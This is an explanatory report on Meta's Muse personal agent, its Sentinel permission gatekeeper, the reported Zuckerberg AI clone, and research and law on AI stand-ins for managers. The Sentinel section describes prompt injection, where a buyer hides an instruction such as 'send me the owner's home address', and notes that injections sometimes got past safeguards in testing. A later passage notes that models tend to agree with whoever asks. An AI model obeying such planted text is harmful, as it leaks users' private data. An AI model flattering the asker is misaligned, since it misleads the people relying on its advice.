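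Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent needs a model that can break a goal into steps, choose a tool such as a browser or a calendar for each one, read the result and recover when something goes wrong. Meta worked on these skills over the summer. In July it released Muse Spark 1.1, which Zuckerberg described in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) as very good at using computers and other tools. Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September, with further improvements in coding and agentic tasks. Wang said these would help with personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta launched the Muse agent on 8 September.

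Zuckerberg had sounded less confident in early July, when he told employees that agents were progressing slowly. Reuters' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* reported the remark together with his comments on Meta's reorganisation, so he may have meant agents that do Meta's own work rather than a product for the public. Four weeks later he told investors that Meta had not yet shipped personal agents but would do so "at some point soon".

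### How the Muse agent works

When Meta launched the agent, it said users can talk to it in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp, much as they would message another person (Meta, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, they can also name it, choose an avatar and adjust how proactive it is.

Suppose a user writes, "I want to sell my car by the end of the month for a good price." Muse helps her make a plan and starts carrying it out. It can open a browser to compare the prices of similar cars, fill in an advertisement form and negotiate with buyers. If she closes the app, Muse keeps working and contacts her when something changes or it needs her approval.

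Muse also remembers things Nora has mentioned only once, so it can make suggestions she didn't ask for. In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse could turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and remember what her friends can't eat before it sends the invitations. It can also make documents, web pages and small tools such as a spending tracker.

#### The virtual machine

Muse does this work on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud that only Nora's agent uses. The machine holds the agent, her data and the login details for any service she connects. She can watch the browser while Muse uses it.

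This arrangement makes Muse easier to set up than OpenClaw, because Nora has nothing to install. It also limits some kinds of damage. An agent running on her laptop might delete her photos by mistake, but Muse can reach only its own machine and the accounts she has connected. If she lets it manage her email, a mistake there could still be serious.

Meta says Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. They stay in secure storage, and a separate part of the system supplies them when a website needs them. For purchases, the payment company Stripe can create a single-use card number, so the shop never receives Nora's real one.

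#### Sentinel and permissions

A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. When Muse tries to use the internet or a connected service, Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or asks Nora. Sentinel might let Muse read car advertisements without asking her, but Muse is supposed to check with her before emailing a buyer or paying for anything.

A separate gatekeeper is useful because an agent reads text written by strangers. A dishonest buyer could hide an instruction in a message, such as "send me the owner's home address", and the language model might treat it as a command from Nora. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Even if the trick works on Muse, the address can't leave the machine unless Sentinel lets it through. However, Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that prompt injections sometimes got past the safeguards in tests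 before the launch.

Nora can let Muse read her email without letting it send any. According to Axios, she can also limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a set period. Meta's executives said they had tried to limit approval requests because people who get them constantly start to accept them without reading. Muse therefore does lower-risk tasks that she has already authorised without asking again. Nora gets fewer interruptions but sees less of what Muse does, unless she checks the log of its past and planned actions.

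A user's permission isn't always enough for an agent to act for her, because other companies also decide what agents may do on their services. The restaurant-booking company Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

#### Prices and advertising

Muse is free for ordinary use. Heavy users can pay $20 a month for the Power plan or $100 for the Maximum plan. Wang told Axios that the paid plans help cover the cost of computing.

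Meta shows no advertisements in Muse and promises not to share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with its advertising systems. However, Meta can train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Meta has also promised a confidential version before the end of 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta could not read it.

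Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. This could give Meta a reason to favour sellers who pay, even without advertisements. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, points out that Meta would gain more influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend their money.

### What happened after the launch?

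Early evidence suggests that Meta succeeded in making an agent easier to use than OpenClaw. Bell tested it for a few days for Engadget and reported "very little learning curve" in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (2026). It is less clear how useful people will find it once the novelty wears off. In late September, Newton asked in *Muse is having a moment* (2026) whether consumer agents were the future or a mirage.

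A few weeks after the launch, more than three million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than four million were using it in some way. On 21 October, Zuckerberg told investors that over ten million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that a quarter of them used it every day. About 2.5 million daily users is a lot for a six-week-old product, but Meta's other apps have 3.64 billion worldwide, and Zuckerberg wants personal agents to reach billions of people too.

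Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week because people bought more than either company had expected. These figures help explain Meta's interest in sales fees. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter, so even modest fee income would make it less dependent on advertisers.

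Li said on the October call that Meta was working with Shopify, Walmart and other partners on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how customers' agents and businesses' agents interact securely. A customer's agent could then request a price from a shop's agent instead of clicking through the shop's website. Li expected businesses to adopt this unevenly, because some don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

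Muse is also expensive to run. Meta spent almost $35 billion on AI servers, data centres and other infrastructure in the third quarter, and its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported that Zuckerberg planned to make Muse use computing power ten times more efficiently within a year and hoped for large profits within several years.

Meta had also released Muse Wonder by the time of the October call. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) quotes a statement in which Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model". A frontier model is among the most capable in the industry. In September, Wang had described Muse Spark 1.3 as very competitive with frontier models, but Zuckerberg's word "first" implies that Meta did not consider Muse Spark 1.3 quite a frontier model.

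### The business agent

Meta's business agent developed earlier than the personal one and has received less attention. In April, Li reported that businesses' AIs were handling more than ten million conversations a week on Meta's messaging apps, up from one million at the start of the year. By July, more than a million businesses were using the agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales. The April figure is for conversations and the July figure is for businesses, so they don't show how fast the service grew between those months.

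Li's main example in July was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Customers can choose a car and pay for it in a single conversation with its WhatsApp agent. In one month, Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44 per cent higher than a year earlier, and the agent handled 85 per cent of the conversations without human help. The bookings might have grown anyway as more customers switched to WhatsApp, and Meta naturally chose a success story. Still, the example shows that a company can let an AI speak for it in thousands of routine conversations.

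Zuckerberg also wanted the agent to summarise these conversations for the owner and report what customers had been asking for. He said Meta would like to eventually offer a "business-in-a-box" service that helps someone start and run a company.

### The clone, the CEO agent and the Muse agent

| | The clone | The CEO agent | The Muse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Employees who want Zuckerberg's view, and Zuckerberg, who can't talk to them all | Zuckerberg | The person who sets it up |
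| Whom it speaks as | Zuckerberg | Itself, as far as anyone has reported | Itself, under a name the user chooses |
| Whether it acts | Reportedly only talks | Reportedly only finds information | Browses, sends email, books and buys, with permission |
| What it knows | Zuckerberg's manner, public statements and recent thinking on strategy, according to one person | Information about Meta, from sources nobody has described | What the user tells it and what is in the accounts they connect |
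| Status on 5 December 2026 | Reported in April as at an early stage; Meta has not confirmed it | Reported in March as unfinished but already in use | On sale since September |

### Is the clone closer to a character or to a personal agent?

The Financial Times called the clone an "AI character" and placed it in a wider programme of photorealistic characters. Its design also fits that category, because its personality should stay the same whoever is talking to it, whereas Muse adapts to its user. If two engineers asked whether to delay a launch, each one's Muse agent should consider what that engineer wants to achieve, while a good clone would give both of them Zuckerberg's opinion.

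The clone also fits poorly with the idea of personal superintelligence. Zuckerberg says he wants AI to help people pursue their own aims instead of centralising control, but the clone would help thousands of employees pursue his. Chief executives normally want that, and it may make the company run better. Of the two, the CEO agent is the personal agent, since it looks things up for the person who uses it, as Muse does.

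Even so, the CEO agent and Muse may be alike only in purpose. Nobody has reported that they share any software, or that Meta developed Muse from the tool Zuckerberg was using in March. The CEO agent reportedly only retrieves information, while Muse can spend its user's money. Zuckerberg's remark about prototypes leaves open the possibility that the CEO agent began on another company's model, as the employees' tool Second Brain did.

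The clone and the personal agents may be linked by how Meta built them. They could share a laboratory, a language model and a voice system, and each depends on information about one person, though only some of this is documented.

| Possible link | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | MSL makes the Muse models and, according to unnamed people, has explored new AI characters | MSL is building the clone |
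| Language model | The Muse agent launched on Muse Spark, and Meta has promised that new experiences using Muse Spark will follow its old characters | The clone runs on a Muse model |
| Voice | Muse has its own speech model, and Meta bought PlayAI with both characters and its AI assistant in mind | The clone and Muse speak with the same technology |
| Face | Muse has an avatar that moves in real time | The same software animates the clone |
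| Personal information | Muse remembers facts about its user, and the clone reportedly learns from Zuckerberg's statements | Meta uses the same method for both, or passes information between them |

The Financial Times did not say which part of Meta is building the clone. MSL is a reasonable guess, because a realistic clone needs one of Meta's best models.

It is less certain that the clone and the personal agents shared a language model in April than that they share one now. Muse Spark came out only five days before the article, and the clone was already in training. The engineers could have had early access to Muse Spark, or started with an older model and planned to switch. If the project is still running in December, they have probably moved to a Muse model, since Meta has several and has limited its employees' use of Claude.

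The systems for voice and face are the parts the clone most plausibly shares with Meta's personal agents. Meta would have little reason to build separate real-time speech and animation systems for one character when it already had them for millions of Muse users. Even if Meta reused these systems, it might still need extra work to make the clone look and sound like Zuckerberg.

Muse and the clone are each "built around one person," but their tasks are quite different. Muse learns what Nora wants so that it can get it for her, while the clone has to learn what Zuckerberg thinks so that it can answer in his place. Muse can also message Nora when it isn't sure what to do, such as when a buyer offers $8,000 for the car and she hasn't set a minimum price. Nobody has reported that the clone would check with Zuckerberg before answering an engineer, and it would save him little time if it did so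 often.

The two tasks overlap when Muse negotiates. If it tells the buyer that Nora won't accept less than $9,000, it is speaking for her to a stranger. If she chose that figure, Muse is only passing it on. But if Muse worked it out from her past behaviour, it is predicting her opinion, much as the clone would predict Zuckerberg's. Muse will have to make more such predictions if users let it do more without asking.

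Muse's records might even be better material for imitating someone than a set of speeches. Each time Nora approves one offer and rejects another, she reveals a preference. A similar record of Zuckerberg's decisions at work would be valuable for a clone, but it would learn little about Meta's strategy from the uses of Muse he has described, such as baking and martial arts. There is no report that Meta has used his Muse history to train the clone.

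Of the agents Zuckerberg described in April, the business agent probably has the role most like the clone's. Movida's business agent answers many people on behalf of a company whose staff never see most of the conversations, and the clone would answer many employees on behalf of an absent chief executive. No source connects the two projects, so this is only a comparison of their roles. Movida's agent has the easier task, because it can look up answers, such as whether a car is free on Friday.

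## How do employees receive an AI version of their boss?

No Meta employee has publicly described a conversation with the clone, so evidence about how staff might receive it has to come from elsewhere. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at the software company Zapier, where employees judged answers from their chief executive, Wade Foster, and from a bot that imitated him.

### The Zapier experiment

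In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a human, who can be anyone. In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) asked whether a computer could pass as one particular person. They trained an AI on Foster's previous communications, then had his employees read answers, guess whether Foster or the AI had written them, and say how helpful each answer was.

Foster's employees mostly couldn't tell which answers came from the bot. They correctly identified the bot's answers 59 per cent of the time, when guessing would have got them to 50. If they were sure about some of the bot's answers and guessed at the rest, they would need to have been sure about only 18 per cent, because guessing would get half of the other 82 per cent right.

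Employees found an answer less helpful when they believed the bot had written it, even if Foster had written it himself. Their suspicion may have lowered their opinion of the answer, or a vague answer may have made them suspect the bot. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a general audience, using labelled public statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them. People rated answers labelled as AI less helpful, whoever had written them, so the label alone is enough to lower the rating.

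The effect of labeling an answer as AI matters more for the clone than whether employees can guess its source, because anyone who opens a chat with a photorealistic Zuckerberg knows it isn't him. Employees would therefore value its answers less even if the imitation were perfect. But Foster's employees were comparing the bot with Foster, whereas most of Meta's staff would be comparing the clone with no answer at all. They may be glad of a reply even if they would have valued it more from Zuckerberg himself.

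The experiment measured how helpful an answer seemed, not whether the employee made a better decision afterwards. It also used written answers, and a moving face could make a clone more engaging or more unsettling.

### Managers who write with AI

Later studies have mostly looked at the more ordinary case of managers using AI to help write emails. Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and Anthony Coman of the University of Florida showed 1,100 people emails from managers congratulating staff and highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall.

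Readers minded light use of AI by supervisors much less than heavy use. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 95 per cent considered a supervisor's message professional when AI had contributed little, compared with 69 to 73 per cent when it had contributed heavily. Even fewer, 40 to 52 per cent, thought supervisors who relied heavily on AI were sincere, ScienceBlog reported. According to PsyPost, participants were also less likely to believe that such supervisors were the true authors of their messages.

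The University of Florida also says that employees can often detect AI-written text. Cardon and Coman's experiment is poor evidence for that, because participants saw the AI-written text highlighted. Employees at Zapier had to identify it themselves and did only slightly better than chance.

People's reactions to AI-written messages depend heavily on the type of message. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic (2025) had 261 people judge the writers of six kinds of text before and after learning how much AI had contributed. Learning about the AI generally made the writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, and the drop was steepest for social and interpersonal writing. Participants said the writers had made less effort and seemed less sincere. If the same holds for the clone, employees would accept its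 summary of Meta's hardware strategy more readily than its congratulations on a promotion.

Nakano and colleagues also found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of it, and some appreciated it. That should help Meta, whose staff know far more about AI than most people. Attitudes toward AI also mattered in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes in its review of earlier research. People consistently trusted others less after learning that they had used AI, but the loss was smaller among participants with a positive view of the technology. Schilke and Reimann traced the loss to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that readers did not regard using AI as a proper way to do the job.

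Not every experiment finds a penalty. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) predicted that readers would prefer posts rewritten by AI because they were clearer, but found no difference in how trustworthy or transparent the posts seemed. Readers could barely tell which posts AI had altered, and when in doubt they assumed a person had written them. The study also cites a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect on whether people believed the content. Those readers were judging information from strangers, though. Employees value a congratulatory email from their boss mainly because the boss took the trouble to write it, so it means less if AI wrote it.

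### What managers and workers expect

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that learns from a manager's communications and decisions and stands in for that person. This is closer to the reported clone than an AI-polished email, which a manager still decides to send. They held six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers from fields including technology, healthcare and government. Each participant wrote a short story based on a real situation from work, imagining that a clone had replaced the manager. The others then responded in character.

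The stories were more favourable than the email studies might suggest. Participants liked the idea of a clone that could answer when the manager was travelling, and one worker said it would feel more approachable than sending the boss a "cold email". Some thought it would pass on decisions more faithfully than a chain of human intermediaries. "Even though it's a clone, it's your leader's clone," said a design team's manager, contrasting it with another person who might distort the message. Another manager imagined setting limits in advance. Her team could then ask the clone whether she would be happy with a decision, and it would alert her when the matter needed her own judgement.

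Workers objected when the clone took over conversations they valued. A junior programmer said one-to-one meetings and casual chats were chances to impress a manager, and she needed to do that to get promoted. She said sending a clone would feel disrespectful. Others would have taken the clone as a sign that their work was unimportant. One saw no reason to respect a manager who wouldn't make the effort to work with him.

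Managers and workers also disagreed about which meetings mattered. A vice-president considered induction sessions for new staff repetitive and entirely replaceable. A worker with less than two years' experience said induction was exactly when she would want a real person. Participants suggested giving employees a protected right to ask for a human, because a junior employee might not feel able to refuse the boss's clone.

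The workshops can't show how people would behave with a real clone, because nobody used one. The participants were 24 to 45 years old, and most had small or medium-sized teams. They usually pictured a manager they saw every week, and much of their resentment came from the thought of losing that manager's attention. An engineer at Meta who has never spoken to Zuckerberg has no such attention to lose, but a vice-president who used to see him every week and now saw the clone instead would have good reason to resent it.

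In Hu and colleagues' account, employees' trust in a manager's clone comes from their trust in the manager. People in the workshops said they would be more open with a manager's clone than with a generic bot if they already trusted the manager. They also expected that trust to weaken if the clone misread the manager's intentions or if they couldn't tell whether the manager or the clone had sent a message. If that is right, employees would at first trust even an excellent clone of Zuckerberg only about as much as they trust Zuckerberg himself.

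### What other executives use their AI versions for

Several executives had AI doubles before Zuckerberg, but most of the well-known examples are much simpler than his reported clone. Quartz lists several, and SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, adds the head of Customers Bank. ARY News cites Uber's example, which its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, mentioned on a podcast.

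| Executive | What the AI version is for | Who decides what it says |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna | Presenting quarterly results | The company, in advance |
| Eric Yuan, Zoom | Delivering part of an earnings call | The company, in advance |
| Sam Sidhu, Customers Bank | Delivering prepared remarks on an earnings call | The company, in advance |
| Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber | Letting staff rehearse presentations before giving them to him | The model, in reply to staff |
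| Sam Liang, Otter.ai | Handling the routine part of meetings | The model, in reply to others |

The avatars at Klarna and Zoom, both from 2025, and the later one at Customers Bank presented scripts. Someone at the company could check every sentence before investors heard it, and the AI supplied only the face and voice. Siemiatkowski's avatar at Klarna introduced itself as "my AI avatar", so there was no deception. If investors sat through it without complaint, that would be very weak evidence of how an engineer would feel if criticized by an avatar whose words nobody had read first.

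Zoom's CEO, Eric Yuan, had his avatar deliver prepared material on a call, then took questions himself. He did so even though Zoom has been developing digital stand-ins for meetings, which gave him a reason to show one off. The reported Zuckerberg clone would go further and answer employees' unscripted questions.

Liang's "Sam-bot" is more ambitious. Otter.ai, which makes meeting transcription software, has been training it on thousands of hours of his meetings, and he considers about 90 per cent of what comes up in them routine. The hard part would be getting the bot to recognise the other 10 per cent in time to bring him in. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also has a digital twin, but he has used it for the public, at live events and on social media.

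The closest parallel to the clone, "Dara AI", had a different origin. Some Uber employees built it themselves to practise before presenting to the company's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. A team can use the bot's objections, to a budget for example, to prepare a better defence. The bot may also raise an objection that Khosrowshahi never would, in which case the team loses an hour and finds out at the meeting. Such mistakes have limited effect because Khosrowshahi still hears the pitch and makes the decision himself.

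A clone used to rehearse presentations is probably the easiest kind of boss clone for employees to accept. They choose when to use it, and it prepares them for the real person instead of replacing him, so they have no reason to feel snubbed. Its popularity at Uber is unknown, as is whether rehearsing with it improves presentations. Staff at Meta could rehearse with the Zuckerberg clone in the same way, but the Financial Times described a project the company started so that employees would feel closer to its founder.

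### The workplace the clone would enter

Trust in Meta's leaders was under heavy strain in 2026. In January, Zuckerberg and his senior executives met at his compound in Hawaii and devised a plan called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. Katie Paul revealed it in a Reuters article, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (26 August 2026). The article draws on internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people, so the plan is far better documented than the clone.

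Under Project OT, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would supervise the agents. Executives explored scenarios in which many teams would shrink by as much as 60 per cent. Meta planned rounds of layoffs for May and November. One human-resources executive expected the cuts to match or exceed those of three years earlier, when Meta laid off about a quarter of its staff.

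Meta confirmed that the plan existed and confirmed the 60 per cent figure, but said the figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company said it had always considered reassigning people instead of laying them off, and had never intended to cut 60 per cent of its whole workforce.

An internal "AI-Native Playbook" called for replacing groups of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder". Each unit head would oversee 30 to 50 builders, with fewer middle managers. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

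On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, and it moved 7,000 others into AI roles the same week, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Reuters could not establish why he called off the planning. Employees were already in revolt, and Meta's data suggested that the agents were falling short. Code changes to internal systems had risen 220 per cent in a year, but changes that reached users only 36 per cent. Serious technical and security incidents were up 40 per cent.

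#### The tracking software

Many employees were angriest about software that Meta installed on their computers in the United States. It recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents so that AI agents could learn to use a computer as people do. Many employees concluded that they were training their own replacements. Employees posted many complaints on the internal network, and some confronted Bosworth, who led the AI overhaul.

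Meta paused the programme in June. IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026) attributes the decision to the backlash and to a privacy scare that exposed how much data the software was collecting.

Some participants in Hu and colleagues' workshops hoped employees would tell a clone things they wouldn't dare tell their manager. But Meta employees whose keystrokes the company has just been recording are likely to ask who can read their conversations before they confide in an AI version of its chief executive. Meta would need to give a clear answer, and some employees might not believe it.

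#### The revolt

Some employees replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants. Others posted "expletive-laden rants" on internal message boards, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI* (Tangermann, 2026). WIRED reported that an employee interrupted a staff meeting in June. Efforts to organise workers gained momentum, and the share of favourable responses in Meta's half-yearly Pulse survey fell from 74 to 55 per cent.

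After the layoffs, Zuckerberg tried to repair the damage by telling staff that he did not expect any more company-wide cuts in 2026 and promising better snacks and hackathons. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*, reported that Zuckerberg admitted in June that Meta had "made mistakes" in an overhaul expected to affect about 20 per cent of its employees. That share roughly matches the 8,000 employees Meta laid off plus the 7,000 it reassigned. Meta also let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams.

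None of these reports shows that the clone was part of the plan to cut jobs. The agents in Project OT were supposed to do employees' work, while the clone was supposed to talk to employees. Accounts of the Reuters findings do not mention the clone. The clone project and the plan for job cuts did overlap in time, since the Financial Times described the clone five weeks before the layoffs, when Reuters had already reported that large cuts were coming.

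Employees could still suspect a connection. When a unit head has up to 50 people, each gets less feedback from a human manager, and a clone that offers feedback could look like the substitute. Kenny Pyle, SHRM's lead technology analyst, has said that if companies could rely on a cloned chief executive's feedback, layers of management "could potentially become obsolete". But Pyle was speculating about companies in general, and nobody has reported that Meta reasoned this way.

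The Pulse score measures general sentiment, not trust in Zuckerberg, so it can't show how much of employees' trust in him would have extended to the clone. But 2026 was clearly a bad year for the clone to depend on that trust.

### The case for the clone

The best argument for a clone is that Zuckerberg doesn't have time to talk to every employee. Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 who were leaving. If he gave each of the remaining 67,000 or so ten minutes, it would take him more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. Most employees will never have a conversation with him, but a clone could at least give them an informed guess at his view at any hour.

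Rehearsal is another sensible use, for the reasons that apply to Dara AI. A team about to present to Zuckerberg could ask the clone for his most likely objections and prepare for them. This would be useful even if only half of them came up.

Supporters also expect a clone to be consistent. SHRM mentions this as an attraction, and people in Hu and colleagues' workshops hoped clones would stop messages from changing as they passed through layers of staff. A clone could plausibly be consistent about things Zuckerberg has already said, such as which products have priority this quarter. It is doubtful that it would be consistent on new questions, because models tend to agree with whoever is asking.

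The research gives these arguments moderate support. At Zapier, staff often mistook a bot's answers for their chief executive's, and workers in the workshops wanted quicker and less intimidating access to their managers. The evidence is weakest for the idea that talking to a clone would make employees feel more connected to the founder, which was the clone's reported purpose.

### The critics

Carr, of Henley Business School, doubts that an AI boss would serve that purpose in particular. She argues that employees want authentic communication more than extra access, and that knowing a conversation is simulated may make them feel less heard. Henley asked its LinkedIn followers whether an AI version of their chief executive would make them feel more connected. In response, 3 per cent said it would, 68 per cent said they would feel less connected, 23 per cent said it depended on how the company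 used it, and 6 per cent weren't sure.

The result is lopsided, but it comes from a straw poll whose respondents chose to take part, and few of them can have used such a clone. People's answers might change if a clone saved them a week of waiting for a decision. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Quartz found that only 15 per cent of Americans would be willing to work for an AI supervisor. The question was about a direct supervisor who sets tasks and hours, and nobody has reported that the Zuckerberg clone would do either.

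Carr's objection to the timing is stronger. She wrote when Meta was reportedly about to cut one job in ten, and argued that anxious employees need a human presence from their leaders. The studies of AI-written messages support this, since people minded AI most in personal communication, and a message about losing a job is among the most personal at work. SHRM likewise advises companies to leave communication about change and uncertainty to people. A clone that answered questions about layoffs could also frighten thousands of employees with one wrong word.

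Henry Ajder, a deepfake consultant who has advised the UK Home Office, told the Financial Times that employees would find an AI chief executive unnatural and uncomfortable, ARY News reported. He also worried about company culture. Discomfort is a reasonable prediction, given how journalists reacted to small flaws in Meta's holograms of themselves, but it may fade as the animation improves or employees get used to the clone. Meta could also avoid much of the discomfort by leaving out the face. A text version would keep most of the clone's practical value, because employees can read an opinion as easily as hear it.

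Alexandru Voica, head of corporate affairs at the AI video company Synthesia, warned that being able to replace yourself with AI doesn't mean you should. His warning carries some weight because Synthesia sells avatars and would gain if more executives wanted one. Dobra-Kiel, of the consultancy Behave, told Raconteur about executives' AI stand-ins in general, "People follow leaders they believe in, not just voices that sound like them."

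None of these critics had tested the clone. The experimental evidence supports their opinions about sincerity and care better than it supports their implication that employees would reject a clone for every purpose. People in the workshops welcomed one for routine questions, and Uber's staff built one without being asked.

Pyle raised a more practical problem, which would remain even if employees liked the clone. An engineer may not know whom to follow if the clone advises her to delay a launch and her manager tells her to go ahead. Her manager knows the project and has formal authority over her work. The clone has no reported authority, but it has the face and voice of the man who can overrule her manager. Some engineers would ignore the clone, and others would quote it in the next meeting. Meta could remove the conflict by telling everyone that the clone's advice never counts, but employees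 would then lose much of their reason to ask for it. Pyle wondered whether a clone that gave no meaningful guidance would become "more of an organizational mascot".

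## Who answers for what the clone says?

Leila, a hypothetical product manager at Meta, runs a team of eight that is building automatic captions for live video. She asks the clone whether to drop the project, and it says yes, so she moves her team to other work. Six weeks later, Zuckerberg, who would have kept the project, asks in a review what happened to it.

Any imitation will sometimes wrongly predict what its subject would say. What happens to Leila afterwards depends mostly on rules that Meta would need to write before anyone asked the clone a question. Meta has not published any such rules, and the April reports did not mention any.

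### Was the answer an instruction?

Zuckerberg can cancel a project at Meta, but he didn't cancel this one, because he never heard the question. The clone's "yes" was a guess about what he would decide. It was no more an order than if a colleague had told Leila over lunch that Mark would probably drop the captions.

But Leila heard it in Zuckerberg's voice, on a system that his company gave her. The law has long dealt with a similar problem through the doctrine of apparent authority. A company may have to honour a deal that its representative had no permission to make, if the company itself led the other side to believe the representative had permission. The doctrine protects outsiders who deal with a company, so it would not settle an argument between Leila and her employer, but it does suggest asking what Meta had led her to believe about the clone.

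| What Meta has told staff | What Leila should do with the "yes" | Who answers for the lost six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The clone's answers are predictions, never decisions | Treat it as advice and ask someone who can cancel the project | Mainly Leila, if she skipped that step |
| The clone's answers count as Zuckerberg's until he corrects them | Follow it | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| Nothing | Guess | Nobody clearly, so probably Leila |

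Treating the answers as Zuckerberg's own would let a language model cancel projects, which would be reckless unless the clone had done extremely well in tests. Calling them predictions is much safer. Leila is worst off if Meta doesn't say how to treat them, because her superiors can decide afterwards that she should have known better. She would also have little legal protection, since most employees in California work "at will" and Meta could normally dismiss her without giving a reason.

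### Who is responsible?

Meta can't discipline the clone and Leila can't sue it, so responsibility has to fall on people and on the company. Several of them can reasonably be responsible at once. The engineers should answer for avoidable faults, such as leaving an outdated memo in the clone's collection. Zuckerberg should answer for letting the clone give opinions in his name about cancelling projects. Leila should answer for taking an expensive step without checking, provided Meta had told her to check.

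The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

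Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether the words come from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

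The ruling in Moffatt v. Air Canada is less important than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal and other courts don't have to follow it. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools, and as a ruling about chatbots on public commercial websites.

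Even so, its reasoning is a useful guide to Leila's case. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which has five requirements.

| Requirement | Moffatt | Leila |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | Yes, because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service | Unclear, because she is not Meta's customer |
| An untrue or misleading statement | Yes | Yes, if the clone presented its guess as Zuckerberg's view |
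| Negligence | Yes, Air Canada took too little care over accuracy | Depends on how Meta tested and maintained the clone |
| Reasonable reliance | Yes, customers need not check one page against another | Doubtful if every answer carried a warning |
| Loss as a result | Yes, the extra fare | None so far, because Meta paid for the six weeks |

Leila would fail on the last requirement alone. The principle that a company can't deny responsibility for its own software easily extends to staff, but the right to compensation mostly doesn't, because the employer usually bears the loss from bad advice about work.

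An employee could still lose money by relying on a clone. The tribunal took its five requirements from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada case about a worker. Douglas Queen moved from Calgary to Ottawa after an interviewer at the software company Cognos described a major project without telling him its funding was not yet secure. The company later cut the project back and dismissed him, and the court awarded him damages. If the clone told Leila that her job in another city was safe and she sold her house, her claim would look much more like Queen's. American courts apply their own rules, but a careful company would stop the clone from discussing anyone's job, pay or promotion.

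### How could Leila have found out?

Leila couldn't rely on the clone's own word, so Meta would have to build other ways to check.

The clone should label each answer as a quotation or a prediction. Leila's screen might read, "Prediction. Mark Zuckerberg has not discussed this project." A general warning on a policy page would do little, because people forget such pages.

**Citations.** The clone should show what Zuckerberg said, when and to whom. Suppose its "yes" came from a remark in February that teams should stop work on features few people use. Leila could see that the remark was old, concerned another product and didn't mention captions. Software can check that a quoted sentence appears in the document, but only a reader can judge whether it supports the advice. In *Moffatt*, the chatbot's link led to the correct policy, but this did not excuse the wrong summary above it.

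The clone could decline to answer questions about cancelling projects, pay, dismissals, legal disputes and payments. A long list of refused subjects would make it useless, so Meta might instead let it give an opinion on any decision a team can reverse within a week, such as the colour of the captions. It would send other questions, such as whether to abandon the captions, to a person.

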